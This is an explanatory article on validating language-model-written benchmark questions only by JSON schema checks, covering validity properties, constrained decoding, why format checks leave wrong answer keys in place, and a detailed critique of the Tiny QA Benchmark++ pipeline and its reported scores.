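# Schema-only validation of benchmark questions written by language models

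## What a benchmark item is and the ways it can be valid

A benchmark is a set of questions with recorded answers that developers use to measure what a language model can do. People wrote the questions in early benchmarks by hand or took them from exams. Many benchmarks now contain questions and answers written by another language model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024 and found that 31.2% of them used data generated by a language model.

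Schema-only validation is about the lightest check on a question that a model has written. The question goes into the benchmark once a program confirms that it is in the agreed format and has every expected part. Nobody asks the model the question again to see whether the answer changes, or looks the answer up. How much this leaves unchecked depends on what a benchmark question consists of and what people mean by "valid".

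### The parts of an item

In educational testing, an item is a question, exercise or task on a test, according to the assessment glossary of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). For model-written benchmarks, it is convenient to include everything stored with the question, because the generator (the language model that writes the items) produces it all at once. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an item as a question, a reference answer and a set of labels such as question type and intended difficulty.

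Builders often store each item as a JSON object, a plain-text record made up of named fields, each with a value. The item below follows the layout that *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (Koc, 2025) uses for short factual questions.

```json
{
  "text": "What is the capital of Australia?",
  "label": "Canberra",
  "context": "Canberra is the capital of Australia.",
  "tags": {"category": "geography", "difficulty": "easy"}
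}
```

The `text` field holds the question. The `label` field holds the keyed answer, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. That phrase carries no promise of truth: if `label` contained "Sydney", then Sydney would be the keyed answer, and a model under test would have to reply "Sydney" to get the mark. The `context` field holds a supporting sentence, which a user can treat as evidence for the answer or hand to the model as a passage to extract the answer from. The tags let a team break its results down by subject or difficulty. (Programmers also call the name of a field a "key", which has nothing to do with the keyed answer.)

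A multiple-choice item needs a further field for the options. One option is the keyed answer, and the others, called distractors, are wrong. NBME (2021), the American board that develops medical examinations, gives a typical example in its guide for item writers. A 32-year-old man has grown steadily weaker in his limbs over four days, shortly after a respiratory infection, and the question asks for the most likely diagnosis. The keyed answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the distractors include myasthenia gravis and poliomyelitis. Experts would grant that each distractor is somewhat likely but would still agree that the keyed answer is likelier, so the question has one answer largely because it asks for the "most likely" diagnosis.

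### How a generator writes items in bulk

Koc's script shows the simplest method. A standing instruction tells the generator to output JSON with the fields shown above, and to make the context a one-sentence fact that contains the keyed answer word for word. The request then supplies two finished items as a pattern and asks for a number of questions in a given language, category and difficulty, returned only as a JSON list. Changing "French" to "Turkish" in the request produces a Turkish set. The rule about the context requires it to contain the answer, but doesn't require either field to be correct. A generator that has put "Sydney" in the label can still follow the rule by writing "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as the context.

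Larger projects control the output more closely. Zheng and colleagues first condense an existing benchmark into a summary of its topics, terms and constraints, then give the generator quotas for topic, question format and difficulty. After each batch of items, a program checks which quotas are unmet and requests more items to fill them. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) starts instead from a Wikipedia passage. It has a model write eight questions about the passage and keeps the first that passes a series of filters, each of which is another model call.

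Good benchmark questions take subject knowledge and several rounds of revision, and crowdworkers who want to maximise their hourly pay have a reason to hurry and reuse one pattern. A language model writes questions quickly and cheaply, so, as Gill and colleagues point out, a builder can read a sample, change the instructions and regenerate the whole set many times.

Coverage is another reason. Koc has in mind teams that run a French legal chatbot or a Turkish banking agent. A fixed English test is of little use to them, and they may need tests that they cannot publish.

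Another reason to generate items is contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. A model trained on the test can score well by remembering it. Newly written questions should be harder to remember, and *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) extends this expectation to questions whose source material appeared in the training data. Old tests also become less useful as models approach full marks, so builders keep needing new ones. These are all good reasons to generate items, but they are unrelated to whether the keyed answers are true.

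### Exact match and the smoke test

Once the items exist, a program has to score the responses. The commonest rule is exact match, which 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use at least in part. It counts a response as correct only if the response equals the keyed answer after some simple tidying, or normalisation:

score = 1 if normalise(response) = normalise(keyed answer), and 0 otherwise.

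A model's accuracy is the average of these scores over all items. In Koc's version, normalisation lowercases both strings and removes articles, punctuation and surplus spaces, so "canberra." is marked correct but "It is Canberra" is not. The rule is fast and requires no judgement, but it only compares two strings. It does not check what Australia's capital is, so the score is only as trustworthy as the keyed answer.

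Koc's benchmark is a smoke test, a small, fast test meant to catch major failures, not to measure ability precisely. Software teams run smoke tests after each change to a product. With Koc's core set of 52 hand-written questions, a team might block a release whenever accuracy falls below 95%, which allows two errors. A sudden large drop in accuracy on questions this easy probably means that someone has broken the prompt template or the document search. Large benchmarks are far too expensive for such routine use. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a cost of $40,000 for running nine benchmarks once on nine models.

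### Six properties that people call validity

A benchmark item can be valid in one respect and still be worthless because it fails in another. The table lists six properties, and each example has all the properties in the rows above it but lacks the one in its own row. Where an example gives only a question and a keyed answer, the item's other fields are present but not shown.

| Property | An item that lacks it | What can test it |
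|---|---|---|
| It parses as JSON | `{"text": "What is the capital of Australia?", "label": "Canberra"` with no closing brace | A JSON parser |
| It has the required fields | `{"text": "What is the capital of Australia?"}` | A schema check, which compares the fields with a list |
| It is well-posed | "Name a city in Australia." Keyed answer: "Canberra" | A reader, human or model, who tries to answer it without seeing the keyed answer |
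| Its keyed answer is true | "What is the capital of Australia?" Keyed answer: "Sydney" | Outside evidence, such as a document, a database, a calculation or an expert |
| It is plausible | "A teacher who weighs 4 kilograms gains 2 kilograms. What does the teacher weigh now?" Keyed answer: "6 kilograms" | Human judgement, or a rating by a model |
| It measures what the builder claims | "What is the capital of Australia?" Keyed answer: "Canberra", in a benchmark of map reading | Expert review of the content, and statistics on the scores of many models |

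Schema-only validation checks only whether an item parses and has the required fields. Both depend only on the item's text, so a program can check them almost instantly, without knowledge of the subject, and get the same result every time.

A well-posed question can be answered as written and has exactly one correct answer. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi et al., 2026) describes questions that refer to a missing table and multiple-choice items with no correct option. NBME discusses the statement that cystic fibrosis has an incidence of 1 in 2,000, which experts could not agree on without first asking which country and ethnic groups it referred to. Similarly, the answer to "Who is the prime minister of Australia?" depends on a date that the question leaves out. When a question has several correct answers, exact-match scoring can mark a correct one wrong. For example, a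 model asked to name an Australian city gets no credit for "Perth" if the answer key lists only a different city.

Programs can catch a few of these faults, such as a keyed answer of "E" on an item with only four options, but most can be caught only by a reader. NBME recommends checking a multiple-choice item by covering the options and trying to answer from the question alone. "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails this check because a reader who can't see the options has only a vague idea of what is being asked.

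Checking whether an item is true requires a different sort of check, one that uses information from outside the item. Someone who does not know Australia's capital cannot tell that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false just by reading it. A calculator is enough to check sums, and code can be checked by running it, while a point of law may require the statute or a lawyer. A builder can also ask a model the question again and compare the answers, which is called a self-consistency test. This shows whether the answer is stable, but a stable answer may still be false.

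Factuality covers the premises of the question and the supporting text as well as the keyed answer. Suppose the context read "Canberra, founded in 1788, is the capital of Australia." The keyed answer would still be true, but 1788 is when Sydney was founded, and a user who treats the context as evidence would be relying on an error.

Plausibility is the property most easily confused with truth. A plausible item looks like something a competent person would write, or describes a situation that could occur. The item about the four-kilogram teacher is implausible, although its arithmetic is correct. The Sydney item is false but entirely plausible, and a reviewer skimming fifty questions may well let it through. In multiple-choice items, the distractors must be plausible too. If the rival diagnoses in the NBME example were replaced with the names of vegetables, the item would still have a single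 true answer, but anyone could find it. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) uses a rubric for model-written questions that separately rates whether the option marked correct is correct, whether it is the only defensible one, and whether the wrong options reflect real misconceptions. A language model gives these ratings on a scale from one to five. This costs little, but ratings that concern facts are only as good as the judging model's own knowledge.

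The last row of the table is what specialists in testing call construct validity, where the construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In their example, GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is exact match. The link between task and phenomenon can fail even when every keyed answer is right, because a model may find the answer without using the ability being tested. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) build Korean questions in *KLEAR* to test whether a model can apply a rule to a case, and they have to check each candidate question for such shortcuts. A model can also lose a mark despite knowing the answer, as when it knows that the capital is Canberra but puts the name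 in a sentence.

Judging whether a benchmark has construct validity requires examining the pattern of scores as well as the individual items. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic requirements, which go back to psychological testing in the 1950s. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same ability should give broadly similar results (convergent validity), and the correlations should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). A builder needs results from a fair number of models to check either requirement. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, list construct validity among the field's open questions because claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning often do not match what the benchmark measures.

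Construct validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude from the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes validity as a property of how people interpret the scores, not of the test itself. Fifty easy questions about capitals may be enough to support the claim that last night's update did not break the chatbot. They would be poor evidence that one strong model knows more geography than another, since both would probably answer nearly all of them correctly. The table leaves out difficulty for the same reason. Gill and colleagues assess it separately from validity, and how difficult an item should be depends on its use. A smoke test, for example, needs questions that any working system gets right.

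## How a schema check works and what it cannot see

Schema-only validation requires just a short program. The sketch below shows the usual steps. Koc's script follows much the same sequence and makes up to three attempts per request.

```text
make_items(request, required_fields, max_attempts):
    repeat up to max_attempts times:
        reply = generator(request, output_format = JSON)
        items = parse(reply)
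        if parsing failed: try again
        if any item lacks a required field: try again
        for each item in items:
            item.hash = SHA256(item)
            store(item)
        return items
    report failure
```

The program sends the generator a request for questions in JSON, then parses the reply into named fields and values. Parsing fails if the reply is not valid JSON, for instance because a bracket is missing or the generator has opened with a remark such as "Here are your questions". If parsing succeeds, the program checks the field names in each item against a list. If either step fails, it discards the reply and sends the request again. Generators usually choose their words partly at random, so the next reply is likely to be different. Once a reply passes, the program computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each item's text and stores the item in the benchmark.

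The program copies the value of `label` without checking it. A test for the presence of a field accepts even `"label": ""`, because the field exists, although its value is empty. Builders can use stricter tools, which come in roughly three levels of strictness.

### JSON mode, constrained decoding and richer rules

JSON mode makes a model's output parse as JSON without requiring any particular field, so a reply with `question` and `answer` in place of `text` and `label` is still valid JSON. OpenAI's developer guide therefore tells users of JSON mode to check the output with a validation library and retry if necessary, as the loop above does.

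Constrained decoding gives a stronger guarantee. The builder supplies a schema, a document that lists the permitted fields and the type of value each one takes, and the software prevents the model from writing anything that does not fit. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the mechanism. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the schema into a grammar, uses the grammar to work out which tokens are allowed at each step, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, the model can write an opening brace at the start of an item but not halfway through a field name.

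In OpenAI's own tests with complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model produced output that matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A newer model reached 93% with training and 100% once constrained decoding was added. This guarantee of matching output does not hold if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before it finishes. Google also promises adherence to the schema for its comparable feature (*Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, 2025).

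The masking does very little inside a free-text field, though. After the model has written `"label": "`, the mask allows nearly any word, because nearly any word makes a valid string. Both "Canberra" and "Sydney" are allowed, and the choice between them depends on the model's own probabilities, as it would without a schema.

A builder can narrow the choice with more detailed rules. The schema below is for a multiple-choice item and uses only types of rules that OpenAI's guide lists as supported.

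```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["text", "options", "label", "difficulty"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "text": {"type": "string", "pattern": "\\?$"},
    "options": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "minItems": 4,
      "maxItems": 4
    },
    "label": {"type": "string", "enum": ["A", "B", "C", "D"]},
    "difficulty": {"type": "string", "enum": ["easy", "medium", "hard"]}
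  }
}
```

The `pattern` rule requires the question to end with a question mark. The limits on `options` require exactly four options, and the `enum` lists restrict the keyed answer and the difficulty label to a few permitted values. These rules are useful because they reject an item whose keyed answer is "E" or whose difficulty label is "fairly hard", a label that would fall outside every group when a team breaks down its results by difficulty.

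JSON Schema, the usual language for writing these rules, has no general way to compare the values of two fields, so it can't require each item's context to contain that item's keyed answer. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) mentions that consistency across fields may need further validation after constrained decoding. Here, one line of ordinary code can look for the answer in the context. Code can also count how often each letter is the keyed answer across a whole set, but both checks examine only the text of the items.

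A schema check cannot determine whether an answer is true. If an item asks for the current prime minister of Australia, a change of government makes the keyed answer false, but the schema check gives the same result because the item's text has not changed.

A schema can catch some factual errors if its builder puts facts into it. For example, an `enum` list of the world's capital cities would reject "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, but it would accept "Wellington". To rule out every wrong answer, the builder would need a separate rule for this question that permits only "Canberra". The schema would then be a second answer key, and somebody would have to look up the answer before writing it.

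A strict schema may even encourage some errors. OpenAI's guide warns that a model always tries to fit the schema and may invent content when the input is unrelated to the fields. The same could happen in question writing. If the schema requires a supporting sentence, the generator has to supply one even if it has no fact to put there. If the schema requires three distractors, the generator will write three even if the question has only two believable wrong answers. As a partial remedy, the guide suggests letting a field hold an explicit empty value and telling the model when to use it. Benchmark builders could then drop any item containing that value.

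### A false item goes through the check

Suppose the generator returns this item.

```json
{
  "text": "What is the capital of Australia?",
  "label": "Sydney",
  "context": "The capital of Australia is Sydney.",
  "tags": {"category": "geography", "difficulty": "easy"}
}
```

The item parses because its braces and quotation marks balance. Every required field is present, including the two inside `tags`, and the question, the keyed answer and the context are all strings, as required. The item also passes more detailed rules, since the question ends with a question mark and "easy" is a permitted difficulty. Extra code that searches the context for the keyed answer finds it there, word for word. The program therefore computes a hash and stores the item without retrying.

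The context falsely reassures a reviewer here because it looks like evidence, but the same model wrote it in the same reply as the answer. The order of the fields may make this problem worse. A language model writes from beginning to end, so in this layout it has already given "Sydney" as the answer when it writes the sentence that is supposed to support it.

The hash can give the same sort of comfort because it looks technical. SHA-256, the function in the sketch, turns any text into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different string. Two teams can compare hashes to confirm that they ran the same test, and a team can detect whether anyone has edited an item since the program stored it. But the function works equally well on true and false sentences. If a colleague later corrects "Sydney" to "Canberra", the new text no longer matches the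 stored hash, so an integrity check would flag the corrected item after having passed the false one.

### Why retrying does not help

When a reply fails the schema check, the program retries until one passes. These retries protect against false answers only to the extent that the replies that fail on form are also the ones with false answers.

Let T mean that an item's keyed answer is true, and let F mean that the item passes the format check. If errors of form and errors of fact are independent, then

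P(T | F) = P(T and F) / P(F) = P(T) × P(F) / P(F) = P(T).

An item that has passed the schema check is exactly as likely to be correct as an unchecked one. Suppose a builder requests 1,000 items from a generator whose keyed answers are correct 90% of the time and whose output passes the check 85% of the time. The first round yields 850 accepted items, of which 85 have a wrong key. If the builder retries each failure up to twice, the total rises to about 997 items, of which about 100 have a wrong key. The retries fill almost all the remaining places in the benchmark, but the share of wrong keys is still 10%.

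The assumption of independence could fail in the builder's favour. A generator might garble both the format and the facts in a long reply, and the check would then remove false items at a higher rate than true ones. This benefit is limited because the check can't remove more false items than it rejects in total. If 10% of the keyed answers are wrong and 1% of the items are malformed, then even if every malformed item is also false, 9 of every 99 accepted items have a wrong key, which is 9.1% instead of 10%. As formatting tools improve, the check rejects fewer items. With constrained decoding it rejects hardly any, so P(F) is close to 1 and P(T | F) is close to P(T) whether or not the errors are independent.

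In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three small models, with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on artificial puzzles whose answers a program could compute. The models were solving puzzles, not writing questions, but they had to return each answer as JSON. When only the prompt asked for the format, 61.5% of the replies fitted the schema, 19.7% contained the right answer and 12.0% did both. The replies that fitted the schema were therefore right 19.5% of the time (12.0/61.5), almost the same as the 19.7% for all replies, so in this test passing the check gave practically no information about whether the answer was right.

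That match is partly an artifact of averaging, because the relation ran in opposite directions on different puzzles. On two-step arithmetic, 32.2% of all replies had the right answer, but only 10% of the replies that fitted the schema did, so a format filter would have discarded most of the correct replies. On Boolean logic, 36.8% of all replies were right, compared with 82% of those that fitted the schema. A benchmark builder who hasn't measured the relation for a particular generator and subject can't assume that filtering on format helps, or even that it does no harm.

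Ray also names the outcome that matters most, the wrong-valid-schema rate, which is the share of outputs that fit the schema but give the wrong answer. In a benchmark where every item has passed a schema check, this corresponds to the wrong-key rate, the share of items whose keyed answer is wrong. Ray points out that retries help with invalid JSON but not with a wrong answer in valid JSON.

In Ray's main experiment, constrained decoding raised the share of replies that fitted the schema from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0% and the wrong-valid-schema rate rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Much of that rise occurred because wrong answers in broken JSON became wrong answers in valid JSON, but this does not explain the fall in accuracy. A second experiment isolates that fall, because every reply fitted the schema with or without constrained decoding. One of the models filled in 200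 calendar bookings, and its wrong-valid-schema rate was 8.5% when the prompt alone asked for JSON and 52.0% when the software enforced the schema. Nearly all the additional failures were wrong durations, such as a booking of 180 minutes when the request was for 30.

The likely explanation is that a strict format leaves a small model no room to work out the answer. In a smaller run with four models, Ray found that accuracy was 40.7% when the models solved the problem first and then put the answer into JSON, compared with 26.8% when they wrote the JSON directly. These models were very small, and one of them became more accurate under constrained decoding. Ray does not claim that the effect extends to large models, but the remedy is easy enough for a builder to try anyway. OpenAI's announcement suggests a separate field for reasoning, and according to its guide the model fills in fields in the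 order the schema lists them, so a builder can put the reasoning field before the keyed answer. This may improve the answers, but a builder cannot tell from the format check whether it has.

### How far form and content come apart

Most measurements of the gap come from tasks close to question writing rather than from question writing itself. The broadest covers extraction, in which the model copies facts from a document into fields. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the reply with a reference answer that people had written and a model had cross-checked. The models received all the sources as text, including transcripts of page images and recorded meetings. The table shows which model had the highest value accuracy, the share of values that exactly match the reference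 answer, on each type of source. Both columns give more weight to complex schemas.

| Source | Best model | Replies that fit the schema | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Text from page images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

The gap widens as the source becomes harder to read. For one meeting about a product's target market, the correct age range was 15 to 35 and a model returned 25 to 35. Both are well-formed strings in the right field, so a schema check would accept either. When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema through constrained decoding for three models on the meeting transcripts, value accuracy changed by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

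These figures overstate the rate of factual error because the scoring is strict. A model scores zero for a value if it writes "United States" where the reference has "American", or if it lists the right names in a different order. If its reply doesn't fit the schema, it scores zero for every value. Singh and colleagues also report a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words, on which the three models in the table reach 88.4%, 83.7% and 46.4%. So a good part of the gap on page images comes from wording, while the gap on meeting transcripts remains large.

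A builder also can't use these figures to estimate how many answer keys are wrong in a generated benchmark. In extraction, the model has the answer in front of it, while a generator often works from memory, which should be harder. But a generator asked for easy questions can stick to facts it recalls reliably. The models Singh and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also no longer the newest. In a generated benchmark too, a high pass rate on format is compatible with almost any level of accuracy.

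*SLOT* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing with a single model, Qwen-2.5-14B, which was asked to turn sentences of facts into JSON. Two constrained-decoding tools both produced output that fitted the schema 100% of the time, but the content's similarity to the reference was 79.3% with one tool and 53.5% with the other. A larger model from the same family did equally well with both tools, so the difference may be specific to that pairing of model and tool. Still, a team that tracked only schema accuracy would have had no basis for choosing between the tools. When Wang and colleagues generated their own training data, they checked the format and then had a language model judge whether each field could reasonably be inferred from the source text.

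In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) found an even wider spread among four models that turned restaurant orders into JSON. With schema enforcement, every reply fit the schema, but the share of orders that were correct in every detail ranged from 81.3% for the best model to 2.0% for the worst. Some errors would be obvious to a reader. For example, a model accepted an order for a classic burger with pineapple, which the restaurant did not offer. Li's schema could ensure that a quantity was a whole number, but catching this error required comparing the order with the menu.

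*PIPE-Cypher* (Ranganath and Raghavendra, 2026) is the study closest to benchmark writing. They had a model write test items that pair an English question with a query in Cypher, a language for searching graph databases, which store things and the links between them. As a baseline, they let the model write pairs freely and then measured how many would have passed each check. Here, "schema" means the kinds of things, links and properties that the database contains, not the fields of a JSON object. FinBench is a database of financial transactions, and SNB is a social network.

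| Check | FinBench | SNB |
|---|---|---|
| The query has valid syntax | 100% | 99.8% |
| The query fits the database's schema | 80.6% | 59.9% |
| The query runs successfully | 72.3% | 47.8% |
| A judging model accepts the pair | 55.7% | 14.4% |

The syntax check, the nearest equivalent to schema-only validation, rejected almost nothing. A builder who used only this check would have kept virtually all the SNB pairs, although the judge accepted only about one in seven. The drop also differed greatly between the two databases, which could not have been predicted from their syntax scores because both were nearly 100%.

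The last row depends on a fallible judge, a small model of the same type as the generator. Ranganath and Raghavendra compared its verdicts with a person's on 80 pairs from their main run. The judge accepted none of the pairs the person rejected, but it rejected more than a quarter of those the person considered good. The true share of good pairs in the baseline may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows. Even after a correction of that size, most of the SNB pairs would still be unusable.

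Only one of these studies covers ordinary multiple-choice questions, and it used them to produce training data instead of a benchmark. Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) had a model write the questions for *QVAC Genesis III*, a large collection of science texts. Each question had four options and a keyed answer, laid out like a spreadsheet row. A script then rejected about 15% of the rows for faults such as the wrong number of fields or an invalid answer letter. That is a useful estimate of how often a capable model breaks a format when only the prompt enforces it, but it doesn't show how many keyed answers in the remaining 85% were correct.

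The later steps treated those keyed answers as correct. A small student model attempted each question, and if its answer differed from the keyed one, a larger model wrote an explanation of the student's mistake. If the keyed answer was wrong and the student was right, the explanation would be validly formatted but would teach the wrong answer. Vitabile and colleagues leave an expert assessment of the explanations' factual correctness to future work.

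## Tiny QA Benchmark++ and other benchmarks checked mainly for form

Tiny QA Benchmark++ is a finished benchmark that used schema-only validation. A language model wrote most of its questions, a script checked their format, and Koc states that the script did not check their answers. The paper, from May 2025, reports enough scores for a reader to test some of its conclusions.

### How the benchmark came about

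Koc works at Comet, a company that makes software for building and monitoring AI systems. Rerunning large test suites slowed work there on a tool that improves prompts by trial and error, so Koc wanted a test that finishes in seconds. The first version contained only the 52 hand-written questions. They cover about 15 subjects, including geography, calculus, art and calendar puzzles. About two-thirds are labelled "easy" and the rest "medium". Koc based them on well-known facts that nobody is likely to dispute and keeps them fixed, so a lower score points to a change in the system being tested.

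The generator, which came later, shows the model two finished items as a pattern. One asks "What is 2 + 2?" and has the keyed answer "4" and the context "2 + 2 equals 4." The other asks who wrote *1984*, and its context also only restates the answer. The model seems to have followed the pattern closely. A sample item from the French pack asks for 5 + 7 and has the context "5 + 7 = 12.", which is correct, but a model being tested needs very little French to answer it.

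### What the script checks

The check, which Koc describes in an appendix, tests only whether a reply is valid JSON with the expected fields. Koc adds that the main packs did not rely heavily on retries. If that means few replies failed, the check filtered out very little.

Koc then names two checks that the script does not include: self-consistency tests and fact-checking against a knowledge base. Quality depends, in Koc's words, on "the LLM's ability to follow instructions" and on the schema check. Koc may also have read through the packs, but describes no such review.

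The instructions to the generator are stricter than the check. They require the context to contain the reference answer, but Koc lists no test for this, so an item that breaks the rule would still enter the benchmark.

The script applies the same check to every generator, with no stricter setting for small models. Its documentation page, *TQB++ Synthetic Data Generation Toolkit*, includes example commands in which a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model writes history questions in German and a locally run Llama 3 model writes hard literature questions in Spanish. Small models are more likely than large ones to get the facts in such questions wrong.

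Koc also proposes generating new packs just before a test run, for example on a topic that users have recently started asking about. Nobody is then likely to read the items before they begin to block releases. As future work, Koc suggests having a language model judge items during generation, which would be a first check of content.

It is not certain which model wrote the published packs. Koc names o3-mini in the acknowledgements, but in the appendix names gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and adds that the main text refers to it as o3-mini. They are different OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo is an older chat model, while OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason before it answers. Koc set the temperature (how random a model's word choices are) to 1.0 because OpenAI's reasoning models need that setting, which suggests o3-mini. But Koc also justifies the choice of generator by the price and quality of the GPT-3.5 Turbo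 series. The difference matters because o3-mini would probably make fewer mistakes, at least on arithmetic and other questions where step-by-step reasoning helps.

### Scores in four languages

Koc ran eight small and mid-sized open models from the Gemma, Ministral, Mistral and Llama families on the packs. The main measure is exact match. A looser measure accepts a response that is at least 75% similar to the keyed answer, where

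similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

| Language of the generated packs | Exact match, average of eight models | Looser measure, average of eight models | Exact match, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.1 | 86.5 | 94.2 |
| French | 60.0 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Turkish | 36.3 | 43.1 | 55.0 |
| Japanese | 29.1 | 38.8 | 50.0 |

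Koc reports the exact-match averages, and the other two columns are calculated from the scores Koc gives for each model. The English average matches the mean of the four generated English packs and excludes the hand-written questions, on which the same models averaged 76.0. The comparison in the table is fair because it includes only generated packs. However, the generated English questions were easier for these models than the ones Koc wrote.

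Koc interprets the drop outside English as a weakness of the models and recommends the packs for finding such weaknesses quickly. The models are probably weaker in Japanese and Turkish. On the Japanese pack, the larger Mistral model scored 47.5 and the smaller one 7.5. Both scores used the same answer key, so wrong keys could hardly explain the 40-point difference. But the drop between languages could also have other causes, and Koc's design cannot separate them from model weakness.

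Wrong answer keys are one such cause, because the generator may itself know less or write less clearly in Japanese than in English. Readers cannot tell from the scores which items are affected. People make these errors too. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the dataset's author entered 2.197 microseconds from memory as the half-life of the muon, a short-lived particle, but that figure is its mean lifetime.

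Strict matching could also lower the scores, and it is stricter outside English. Koc's normalisation removes the English articles "a", "an" and "the", so the response "The Seine" matches the keyed answer "Seine", but the French response "La Seine" does not. In Turkish, the natural reply "Ankara'dır" ("it is Ankara") does not match "Ankara". The looser measure raises the English average by only 0.4 points but the Japanese average by 9.7. The score of gemma-3-12b, the best model on the Japanese pack under exact match, rises from 50 to 65 (from 20 of 40 items to 26).

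The looser measure is not a reliable correction, though. "La Seine" and "Ankara'dır" still fail it, because a few extra letters make up a large part of a short answer. A wrong year can pass, since "1914" is exactly 75% similar to "1918". Koc looked for a better cut-off and chose 95% because it agreed best with exact match. That method cannot show whether exact match rejects correct answers.

The packs may also differ in difficulty. The generator wrote each one from its own request instead of translating a shared set of questions, and Koc does not claim that people would find them equally hard. The Japanese pack might contain harder questions.

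Two inexpensive steps would narrow this down. A fluent Japanese speaker could check 40 short items in an afternoon. Koc could also have run a much stronger model, since the largest one tested has only 24 billion parameters. If the stronger model had scored 95 on the Japanese pack, most of the keys would almost certainly be sound, and the low averages would reflect the smaller models' limits. Koc left out OpenAI's models partly because an OpenAI model had written the questions, which might give other OpenAI models an advantage, but a strong model from another company would have avoided this.

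The same doubt applies to two ten-item packs of hard questions, one about medicine and one about ancient languages, on which scores were often below 50. Koc takes the low scores as a sign that the generator can produce challenging tests, but a generator is also more likely to get an answer wrong when the subject is obscure.

### A 40-item pack whose scores fit 30 items

Koc's scores contain another oddity, which Koc does not discuss. The inference below is not in the paper, but anyone can reproduce it with simple arithmetic.

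On a pack of 40 items, each correct response adds 2.5 points, so every exact-match score must be a multiple of 2.5. The French, Japanese and Turkish scores all are. Koc describes the English pack as having 40 items, but seven of its eight scores are not multiples of 2.5. All eight fit a pack of 30 items: four models score 93.3 (28 correct), and the other four score 96.7 (29), 90.0 (27), 83.3 (25) and 73.3 (22).

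The pack may contain only 30 items, or ten items may have dropped out before scoring. Six of the eight models also score the same on this pack as on the one labelled as having 30 items, so the two may overlap heavily. Other counts in the paper are also inconsistent. Koc describes a typical pack as 50 items made up of 10 categories with 10 questions each, which would be 100 items.

The missing items probably make little difference to the English average. But they are much easier to catch than a wrong answer key, because the request specifies the number of questions and a program can count those in the reply. The checks that Koc lists test for fields within each item, so a reply with 30 well-formed items passes, just as one with 40 does.

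### The smoke-test defence

Koc has a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. The packs are meant to "detect disasters", and a model that passes should go on to larger tests. Koc also acknowledges that scores on very small benchmarks vary too much to measure small differences between strong models. If a team reruns the same pack every night, a few wrong answer keys lower each night's score by roughly the same amount, and a broken prompt template still causes a sudden drop.

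This defence works better for the nightly rerun than for some of Koc's other uses. Comparing Turkish with English involves two different packs, so their faults do not cancel out. Koc also writes that small generated sets "can effectively rank models by capability", which is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. On the two largest English packs, the smaller Gemma model scores 96.7 and the larger one 93.3, a difference of one item in 30 that a single faulty item could explain.

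Even the hand-written set is a stricter gate than Koc seems to expect. The suggested threshold of 95% allows two errors in 52, but the best of the eight models made five, so the gate would have blocked all eight. Under the looser measure, the same model made two errors and passed, so three of its five failures were close in spelling to the keyed answer. The keys to those three questions are probably right. A team could avoid blocking its own working system by setting the threshold just below that system's score.

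### Other pipelines, from form to content

Other builders check more than Koc does, though many do not establish that the keyed answers are true. One group deliberately checked less. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) examines how well unfiltered questions work for testing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents found by a search. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions with answers for each of four document collections. The team left out round-trip checks, which test whether a question leads back to the document it came from.

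They did not judge the items one by one. They compared the generated set as a whole with about 100 questions per collection that people had written or asked, with answers that people had written or corrected. If both sets rank the same systems in the same order, a builder without human questions can use the generated ones to choose between systems. Kendall's tau measures the agreement:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

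Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For four systems that differed only in how they retrieved documents, average tau was 0.84 when the score was BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and 0.67 for two other measures of similarity to the reference answer. When the systems used different language models, the two rankings often disagreed, and some were partly reversed. These figures are rough because four systems form only six pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

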